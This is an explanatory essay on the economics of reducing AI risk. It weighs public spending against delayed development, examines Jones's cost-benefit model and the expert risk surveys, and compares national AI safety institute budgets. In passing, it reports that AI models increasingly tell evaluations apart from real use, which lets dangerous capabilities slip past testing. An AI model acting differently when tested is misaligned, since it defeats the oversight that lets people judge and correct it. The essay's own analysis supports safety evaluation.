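# Balancing the costs of AI risk prevention against continued AI development

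## Two costs of preventing AI harm: public money and slower development

Governments that want to lower the risks of advanced AI have to decide how much public money to spend and how much delay to accept. A finance minister might have to decide whether to fund a laboratory that tests new models, while a regulator might have to decide whether a company may release its model this month or must first spend two more months on tests. Both would be giving something up now to reduce a risk that nobody can measure well, from a technology that already helps people in medicine, research and office work.

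Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies build them, because training one takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Some possible harms are of familiar kinds, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The most serious is existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Estimates of that risk vary widely.

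In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a gap that arises when a minority gives very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates from superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range predictions, differ from those of specialists by a factor of about ten. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives researchers' personal estimates, including more than 10% within a decade (Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic), about 50% with no stated period (Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and a reported 70%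 within three years (Marcus Williams of OpenAI). These researchers were answering different questions. Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it excludes the measures a government would be considering. Experts' answers also shift with the wording of the question, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AI at this level.

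Even with a trustworthy figure for the total risk, the minister would still need to know how much a particular programme would lower it.

### Paying in money and paying in time

The first cost is public money, which pays for testing bodies, safety research and regulators' staff. This spending appears in the public accounts, and legislators can argue over it.

The second cost is development that comes later or not at all. A company that has to meet a new rule bears a compliance cost in staff, paperwork, testing and product changes. A regulator may delay or block a release. Researchers who move to safety work stop building new capabilities. The cost of delay is the benefits people lose because a capability or product arrives later than it otherwise would. This cost does not appear in any budget, and most of the people who bear it will never know about it.

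Either cost can occur without the other. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates that the United States "effectively 'spent'" about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He is counting reduced economic activity, not appropriations, so a finance ministry that looked only at its own outlays would have missed that cost.

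Comparing either cost with a danger to life requires putting a monetary value on risk. Governments use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States, to value small reductions in the risk of death rather than the life of a specific person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Starting from that figure, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on prevention is justified in most of his scenarios.

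### Four measures, placed by both costs

The table ranks four common proposals roughly, by how each one works. It does not contain estimates.

| Measure | Public money | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Nearly the whole cost | Little, except where it draws researchers away from capability work |
| Duty to publish safety information | Small: staff to read and check the reports | Small: staff time at the companies |
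| Testing before release, with power to block | Moderate, or small if companies pay the testers | Moderate, and large when a release fails |
| Pause | Modest: inspection and enforcement | Very large, for as long as it lasts |

Some American states already impose publication duties on AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators can later use that evidence to write narrower rules. A company can do all this without delaying a model's release.

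He now wants to go further, with rules modeled on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed. The tester might be a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. That choice determines who pays for the testing but doesn't shorten the delay it causes.

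Any delay in AI development holds back what better models would bring, whether or not anyone uses the time well. A pause is the extreme case because it stops all of that progress, and it also requires inspectors. Pacing is milder, but the term has more than one meaning. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm it. He says this does not mean halting training. He also concedes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

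### Why companies left alone spend too little

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the expense with its own expected losses, but much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that governments commissioned, compares the problem with pollution and tobacco. The 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the price of the product does not include.

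*The Security Cost of Intelligence* puts this into a formula. In that 2026 paper, a firm chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it. A planner acting for society makes the same choices, but maximises

W = π − e · p · L

where π is the firm's profit, p the chance of a security breach, L the loss, and e the weight of the loss that falls on outsiders. When e is above zero, the planner never deploys more than the firm would, and may deploy less. The firm need not be reckless for this to hold. Fear of breaches may already have led it to deploy less AI than it would in a world without risk, and it can still be deploying too much.

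A second model, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), covers a risk that all investors share. Each investor treats the level of risk as given, although every extra unit of AI capacity adds to it. The added risk makes a loss more likely for everyone. It also changes how the AI agents in the model behave, so extra capacity adds less output than it would at a fixed level of risk. Under the model's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity leaves people better off. This result does not justify a large cut, and an investor who cuts back alone makes the whole sacrifice but gets only a small share of the benefit.

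Safety research also has up-front costs, and rivals can use the findings without paying for them. This is the standard argument for public grants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to AI. To spare the public budget, the paper also suggests requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which could lead insurers or the companies to fund safety research jointly.

Competition can encourage investment in safety as well as discourage it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Those firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it does not capture the full value its safety work creates for others. Amodei argues that companies can also compete on safety, for instance to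 attract recruits who prefer a careful employer. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but the pressure he describes could be real, and 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over the long term.

The argument that the AI market underspends on safety is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in that market were lacking. Theory gives some confidence that spending is too low, but it does not show by how much, so a government that tries to correct the shortfall can easily overshoot.

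### How a government can spend or restrict too much

When leading AI companies called for safety measures in September 2026, critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*). Some of the good arguments for this view appear in Amodei's own case for regulation. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so a rule can be both burdensome and ineffective. Legislators who write rules before it is clear what form a danger will take may require a lot of paperwork that does nothing to prevent it.

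Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by giving it more compute while it works on an answer, so a threshold based only on training may miss some of the models that matter. Testing rules may also miss risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a testing rule could cause its full delay and still miss a dangerous capability.

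Regulators' incentives can make the problem worse, because the public will blame an agency for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product by a year. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European approval, and Amodei attributes part of that time to pessimistic assumptions about whether new drugs work and are safe. He wants binding rules for frontier models and faster approval for medicines AI helps discover. These positions are compatible, but they require governments to be strict about AI models and lenient about drug approval.

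Money can also be wasted. A grant budget that grows faster than the supply of good researchers will fund weak projects, though that waste is at least visible in the accounts.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that a government is considering a testing programme. The programme costs $3 billion and delays AI products that would bring benefits of $500 billion a year by one month. A month of those benefits is worth about $42 billion, so the total cost is about $45 billion. The programme would make a catastrophe less likely, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (the value a US agency would put on about a million statistical lives). Then

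net benefit = (cut in probability × loss) − budget − cost of delay

If the programme cuts the probability by 1 percentage point, it gains $100 billion, about $55 billion more than it costs. If it cuts the probability by 0.3 points, it gains $30 billion, about $15 billion less than it costs.

The result depends more on the delay than on the programme's budget. Even if the programme were free, the weaker version would fail, because its $30 billion benefit is less than the $42 billion cost of the delay. The stronger version would still pass easily if the budget doubled to $6 billion. If the delay were shorter than about 20 days, even the weaker version would pass. A cut of 0.03 points would justify the $3 billion budget if there were no delay, but with the month's delay it takes about 0.45 points. It therefore matters a great deal whether some researchers are right that much prevention need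 not slow development.

Older models keep working while a new one is delayed, so the $500 billion should include only what the new products would add. The reduction in probability is harder to estimate. The conclusion depends on whether it is 0.3 points or 1 point, while the mean and median estimates of the total risk in the 2023 survey differ by 11 points.

### Late evidence, irreversible harm and rivals

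More evidence would help governments decide how to regulate AI, but it comes late. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Amodei, for example, favoured disclosure rules in 2025 because the form of the risks was unclear. When he later supported mandatory testing, he feared that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

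The case for caution is stronger because a government can shorten a needless delay in AI development, but nobody can undo an extinction. This doesn't settle the matter, since delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

A government that slows its own companies also risks giving up the benefits of faster development for little gain in safety, because rivals abroad may carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. Those who want a halt see the same obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google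 and Meta sent a letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

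## How much it could be worth spending to reduce AI risk

Jones's model assumes that AI development continues at its own pace and that incomes grow with it, so the only choice is how much income to give up for prevention, not whether to delay AI. Jones's 2024 paper covers how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. The model also treats the whole population as one person, so it leaves out voters who disagree and countries that would rather let others pay, both of which real governments have to deal with.

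### The spending rule

The person has an income y, spends x of it on prevention and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ(x), that everybody dies. Spending more makes that chance smaller. Consumption now brings satisfaction u(c), and survival brings βV, where V is the satisfaction from the rest of life and β discounts it because it comes later. The person picks the x that makes this total as large as possible:

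u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

Moving one more dollar from consumption to prevention costs u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar consumed. The gain is the fall in risk, −δ′(x), times what survival is worth. At the best level of spending the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

To express this as a share of income, multiply both sides by x and divide both by u′(c) · c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to prevention, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). On the right, let η stand for the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Formally η = −δ′(x) · x/δ(x), so the rule becomes

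s/(1 − s) = η · δ · βV/(u′(c) · c)

The ratio of prevention spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of that spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

Jones then chooses a low value for each factor. He thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01. At that value, 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He takes 1% over two decades as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. For the value of life, he divides the usual $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, which gives about 180. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

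In the January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had weakened this to "could be optimal". The weaker wording is right because nobody has measured η, and it changes with the amount a country already spends, so 0.01 is a guess rather than a true lower bound.

### Jones's calibration and results

To find the best amount and not just a lower bound, Jones has to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumes that money cannot touch part of the risk and that the rest shrinks by a constant proportion with each further unit of spending:

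δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is the speed at which spending removes it. To set α, he imagines a country devoting its entire GDP to prevention for one year and assumes that this would eliminate a share ξ of the removable risk, which he sets at one half. If the danger arrives in T years, then α = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

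The baseline discounts the future by 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone once their consumption has doubled. Under the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives the other baseline values, the ranges Jones used in simulations, and the optimum when he changes one value at a time.

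| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Optimal share of GDP when only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%; 23.2% if 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% if the share is 20%; 20.8% if 80% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% if the share is 20%; 12.5% if 80% |
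| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% for 5 years; 10.2% for 20 |

In the third row, the optimum falls below the baseline whether spending is less or more effective. This is because prevention that works badly is less worth buying, while a smaller budget is enough when it works very well.

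Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from its range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%.

In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones kept his main conclusion that in most cases it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said this would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and that the average in his simulations was slightly more than 8% of GDP.

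### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones gives an approximate test. The optimum is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) here means the most that people would give up, in years of GDP, to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline, Jones lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, because a person who survives the ten years has fewer years left to live and the benefit comes later. Removing the removable half of the 1% risk is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's GDP. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is well above 1, so the country should spend.

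If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, WTP would fall to 0.12 and the test would give 0.6, so the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the total risk is 0.1%, because the test then gives 0.3.

### Years and decades

The units in this calculation don't match, and the error is large enough to change the conclusion. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so it would cost more than twice what removing all of it is worth.

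The problem is that Jones measures income in two different units. When he sets the effectiveness of spending, one unit is a decade's income, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. When he sets the value of life at 180 times consumption, one unit is a year's income. If both use the same unit, T drops out of the test, which becomes ξ × WTP. In the baseline that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

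A check that doesn't use the model gives the same result. According to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this quarter-point reduction would cost $34 million per expected death prevented, more than three times the value of a statistical life.

With matching units and everything else at the baseline, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. These are the drafts' figures for risks of 0.5% and 1%, because a value of life ten times smaller offsets a risk ten times larger. Optimal spending would be zero in most of the main simulations, in which the risk never exceeds 2%. The 1.8% from the simple formula becomes 0.18% of GDP a year over ten years, or about $56 billion a year for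 the United States.

Jones's model can justify very large budgets, but only for someone who thinks the risk is several per cent. He told Gilson that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action, but that would require prevention to work about two and a half times as well as his baseline assumes.

### What the expert surveys can support

How much is worth spending therefore depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%. The main evidence for the higher figure is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

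Neither number can be used directly as δ₀ in Jones's formula, because δ₀ is the chance that everyone dies within about a decade. The researchers' answers also covered disempowerment, and the question that produced the 5% median had no ten-year limit. Someone who expects the danger in 2060, or who mostly fears that people will survive but be disempowered, could answer 5% and still put δ₀ below 1%.

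The economist Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other doubts when he discussed the paper at a conference. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists several biases that could distort such answers, including overconfidence and the effect of a question's framing. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called the work part of a "well-funded panic campaign".

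The complaint about funding does not show that the answers are wrong. The complaint about framing is more serious, because people asked for the probability of something they have never tried to estimate often settle on a round number such as 5%. These objections are reasons to try a wide range of values, including ones below 1%, but they don't supply a better estimate.

Lashkari also points out that not knowing a probability differs from knowing that it is 1%. A cautious government might plan for the highest probability it finds credible, which would favour more spending. But by the same reasoning, it would also plan for the worst credible estimate of how well prevention works. That estimate is that prevention does nothing, in which case spending on it would be pointless.

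### Covid-19 and asteroids as comparisons

Jones compares AI risk to the pandemic to make large spending figures seem less strange. The pandemic's 0.3% mortality risk cost Americans about 4% of GDP, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In an earlier model, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used a higher early estimate of the pandemic's mortality risk, 0.44%, and concluded that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths.

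The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a big economic loss to avoid deaths, but it is a much weaker guide to how large that loss should be. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was optimal. The 0.3% is also close to the share of Americans who died despite the precautions, about 1.3 million people, rather than the share whom the precautions saved. And people who stayed at home knew roughly how that protected them. Lashkari similarly points out that Covid deaths were identifiable and the cost of preventing them was well defined, while the nature of an investment against AI risk is less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, whose trends are more predictable and whose dangers are more concrete than those of AI.

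In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) considers asteroid strikes, a danger that could kill everyone, and works out what American spending on asteroid defence implies about the value of a life. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending halved the chance of a strike fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about 4,080 expected deaths prevented, or roughly $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

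Her estimate is rough, as she says. It counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population, which overstates how effective the spending was and so understates the implied value of a life. Leaving out those smaller strikes raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below the official value.

This doesn't prove that governments ought to value these lives at a tenth of the usual rate. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, so the low spending may reflect budgets more than what people want. Her two explanations are that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or that they may have trouble judging very small probabilities. She also notes that a country that pays to deflect an asteroid protects everyone else for free. The same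 is true of much spending on AI safety, so each country has a reason to wait for the others.

### Whether $10 million is the right value

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about tiny risks, such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job for slightly more pay. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death won't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times larger, since that is more than most people earn in a year.

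Jones's model accounts for part of this, because each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the one before. But it still starts from a value of life of $10 million. Halving that to $5 million has the same effect on the test for zero spending as halving the risk, so a reader who distrusts the extrapolation can discount the result accordingly.

Adding up the value individuals place on their own survival leaves out other things they care about, such as their grandchildren or the continuation of a culture. For many people, these would make extinction worse than the sum of the deaths, though Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt extinction is bad at all. Calculation can't settle that question, but we can calculate how much the answer affects optimal spending. Jones tries adding one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice as much as the remaining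 life of an average American today. This triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending in his baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With matching units, the same change raises it from zero to about 2.7%.

How much later generations add to the value of reducing AI risk also depends on the risks they will face. If the risk of extinction stays high for centuries, avoiding one catastrophe gives people only a short time before the next. Someone who is very pessimistic about risk should therefore put less value on each reduction, unless the danger falls sharply once people learn to control AI.

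### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Jones holds that prevention is worth a lot even if future generations count for nothing. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley defend the same view for catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They are responding to longtermists, who hold that the effects of present decisions on the distant future matter enormously. Shulman and Thornley object that if trillions of future lives are at stake, this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a minuscule cut in the risk, and no democratic government could run its policy that way.

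Their alternative is the method governments already use for road safety and pollution rules. It compares the cost of a measure with what citizens would pay for their own safety. They would let a government add what its citizens would pay for the sake of future people, then fund every measure that costs less than the total. Because the government would assess each measure separately, a cheap and effective programme could qualify even if spending 1% of GDP would not.

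The break-even calculation in the table assumes there are 340 million Americans, values each of their lives at $10 million, and places no value on anyone else's. The last column shows how much Jones's baseline assumes the spending would reduce the risk when the total risk is 1%.

| Total spending | Expected deaths it must prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed | Cut in Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
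| $1 billion | 100 | 0.00003 percentage points | 0.00001 points |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 0.003 points | 0.001 points |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 31,000 | 0.009 points | 0.003 points |
| $31 trillion (one year's GDP) | 3.1 million | 0.9 points | 0.25 points |

On these figures, Jones's assumed programme achieves about a third of the risk reduction it needs to pass. That shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty about ξ. If prevention worked four times as well as he supposes, the $1 billion, $100 billion and $310 billion programmes would all pass. Valuing foreign lives at even a fraction of American ones would also reduce the effectiveness required, since extinction would kill about 8 billion people.

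Critics have raised moral and practical objections to Shulman and Thornley's approach. The moral objection is that many moral views, including some that don't depend on trillions of future lives, treat the end of humanity as a special kind of loss, which a method based on personal safety will undercount. The practical objection is that cost-benefit tests influence officials making routine decisions but persuade few voters or politicians. Asteroid defence fits that pattern. It had public support but received very little money for ten years after Congress ordered NASA to track dangerous asteroids.

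### Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes

All of these calculations require an estimate of how effective the spending would be, and no such estimate exists. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model lie less often, but they cannot run an experiment to measure how a larger safety budget changes the risk of extinction. Translating test results into a change in the probability of catastrophe therefore takes judgment, and experts already disagree widely about the total risk.

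Willingness to pay is easier to estimate than the effectiveness of spending, but it measures only what success would be worth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate welfare across a range of futures, from abundance to extinction, and find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid even a small extinction risk. They conclude that current efforts on AI safety are insufficient, but this follows only if additional money would reduce the risk. In his slides, Jones calls the willingness-to-pay argument "incomplete" until it includes the effectiveness of mitigation. Models of how fast to develop AI have the same weakness, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the paper's numerical results as a scenario built from risk judgments.

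Readers raised the problem immediately when Jones's paper was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one reader who had not yet opened the paper asked how much risk reduction it assumed per dollar. The same reader feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

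Spending on AI safety can speed up AI development, because a technique that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful. A sudden, large increase in funding would also reach many projects before anyone had learned to tell the good ones from the bad.

Another commenter compared the $10 million value placed on a life with charities that save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. This is a strong objection for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. It has less force for a government deciding how to protect its own citizens, because the $10 million reflects what those citizens would pay for their own safety. Even so, a programme that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best use of the money.

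Jones considers $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, "straightforward to justify". The table suggests that this spending would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points to be worthwhile, which may be possible but is hard to support with evidence. The case for the first $1 billion is stronger, even though each dollar must reduce risk by the same amount, because a government can start with the most promising work and already qualified researchers, and stop if the results are poor. It will also learn something about how well the work reduces risk that it couldn't learn from a model.

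Much larger sums might not buy safety without also slowing AI down. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, which he doubts will happen because AI is too valuable. He overstates the point, since testing and better security can help without a dramatic slowdown. But Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect development, so it is hard to separate how much a country spends on safety from how fast it builds AI. Even a research grant can slow development if it pays for compute, because chips are scarce and those running safety experiments are not available to train new models or serve customers. Jones's model leaves out this effect because he assumes that income grows at the same rate however much the country spends on prevention.

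## What governments spend on AI safety

Actual budgets for AI safety are far smaller than the sums in these models. The main American body that tests frontier AI systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has £66 million.

Budgets this small are easy to justify. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, CAISI has to prevent one expected death a year to be worth its cost. With the $84 million budget that one think tank recommends, it would have to prevent about eight. Helping hospitals prepare for one serious AI-run cyberattack could be enough, so the justification doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction. It is less clear how much safety a larger budget would buy, because money isn't the only thing these bodies lack.

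### Why the figures for CAISI differ

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its work more towards national security and foreign AI. By October 2026, news reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

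Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the official statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's existing base as $11 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so $10 million is the better figure now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, also gives $10 million.

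Proposals for fiscal 2027 vary more. President Trump requested $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the request at $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase from the amount Congress had enacted for NIST's AI work without adjusting it for inflation. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, which would also have to cover a NIST grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. That would be 50% more than in 2026, but some of the increase would go to chips instead of testing models. Congress had not settled the amount by November, and a stopgap funding law expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

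A separate House bill would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

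### What a bigger budget would pay for

Testing a frontier model takes more work than giving it a set of exam questions. Staff first have to design tasks that reveal a specific danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and some of these tasks require experts from other agencies. They then try the model with different software tools and instructions, since a model that fails with one set-up may succeed with another. Afterwards they read the model's written reasoning, which can run to hundreds of pages, to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Testers who skip this step may overestimate or underestimate the danger.

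Trump's request would add $16 million and 34 posts for such work, taking NIST's whole AI staff from 93 to 127. Of the money, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Salaries would make up less than a quarter of the increase in the first year, and much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications.

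NIST plans to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if it gets the funding increase and four if it doesn't. From 2029, it would publish twelve a year with the increase and five without it. The number of reports is a weak measure of success because a centre could reach its target by testing the easy cases.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. To get this figure, the think tank divided the tasks into four kinds of work and estimated the staff each would require:

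- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and track AI progress around the world
- $10.2 million to share findings, help write international standards and work with industry
- $3.5 million to bring AI researchers into government

These add up to $52 million, enough to employ about 150 technical staff at IFP's estimate of about $350,000 each per year. IFP gets that figure by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs. It then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and 10% for further overheads. On top of that total, it allows 10% for outside contracts and 8% for compute. A rough calculation with these rules gives $74 million to $79 million, which is most of the $84 million.

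IFP also estimated that a smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It would run basic tests for the gravest risks and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Trump's $27 million request would roughly pay for this version. The administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that IFP says were much better at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help.

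The $84 million estimate could be too high or too low. IFP consulted people who work in AI testing, and they may overrate how much of it the government should do. But IFP also assumes that most tests can run for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic when models improve from month to month and are getting better at recognising tests. The estimate allows less than $6 million a year for compute, which may not be enough if testers have to run many copies of a model for days at a time.

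### Britain, the European Union and Canada

The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how well their safeguards work and how people can keep control of AI systems. It also releases some of its testing software free for other researchers to use.

AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can mobilise over £15 million in grants. Adding either sum to the £66 million would be wrong, because other researchers also use the computers and the grant figure isn't annual.

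The British government spends almost £1 per resident on AISI, while the American government spends about 3 cents per resident on CAISI. AISI receives roughly 0.005% of British public spending, which is about £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of about $7 trillion in federal spending would be around $350 million, or 35 times what CAISI has. IFP calculates that matching Britain's share would take $850 million a year, which looks too high.

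No comparable figure exists for the EU AI Office, because it is part of the European Commission and draws on the Commission's larger budgets. When the Commission set out the office's structure in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in five units, covering the safety of the most capable models, regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation, and uses of AI for the public good. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a person, 140 staff would cost about $49 million a year, but that is an American rate and only some of the staff work on safety. The office also enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so it needs lawyers as well as engineers.

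Canada spends less, having committed C$50 million over five years (about US$7 million a year) to an AI safety institute in its 2024 budget.

### Spending on safety and on promoting AI

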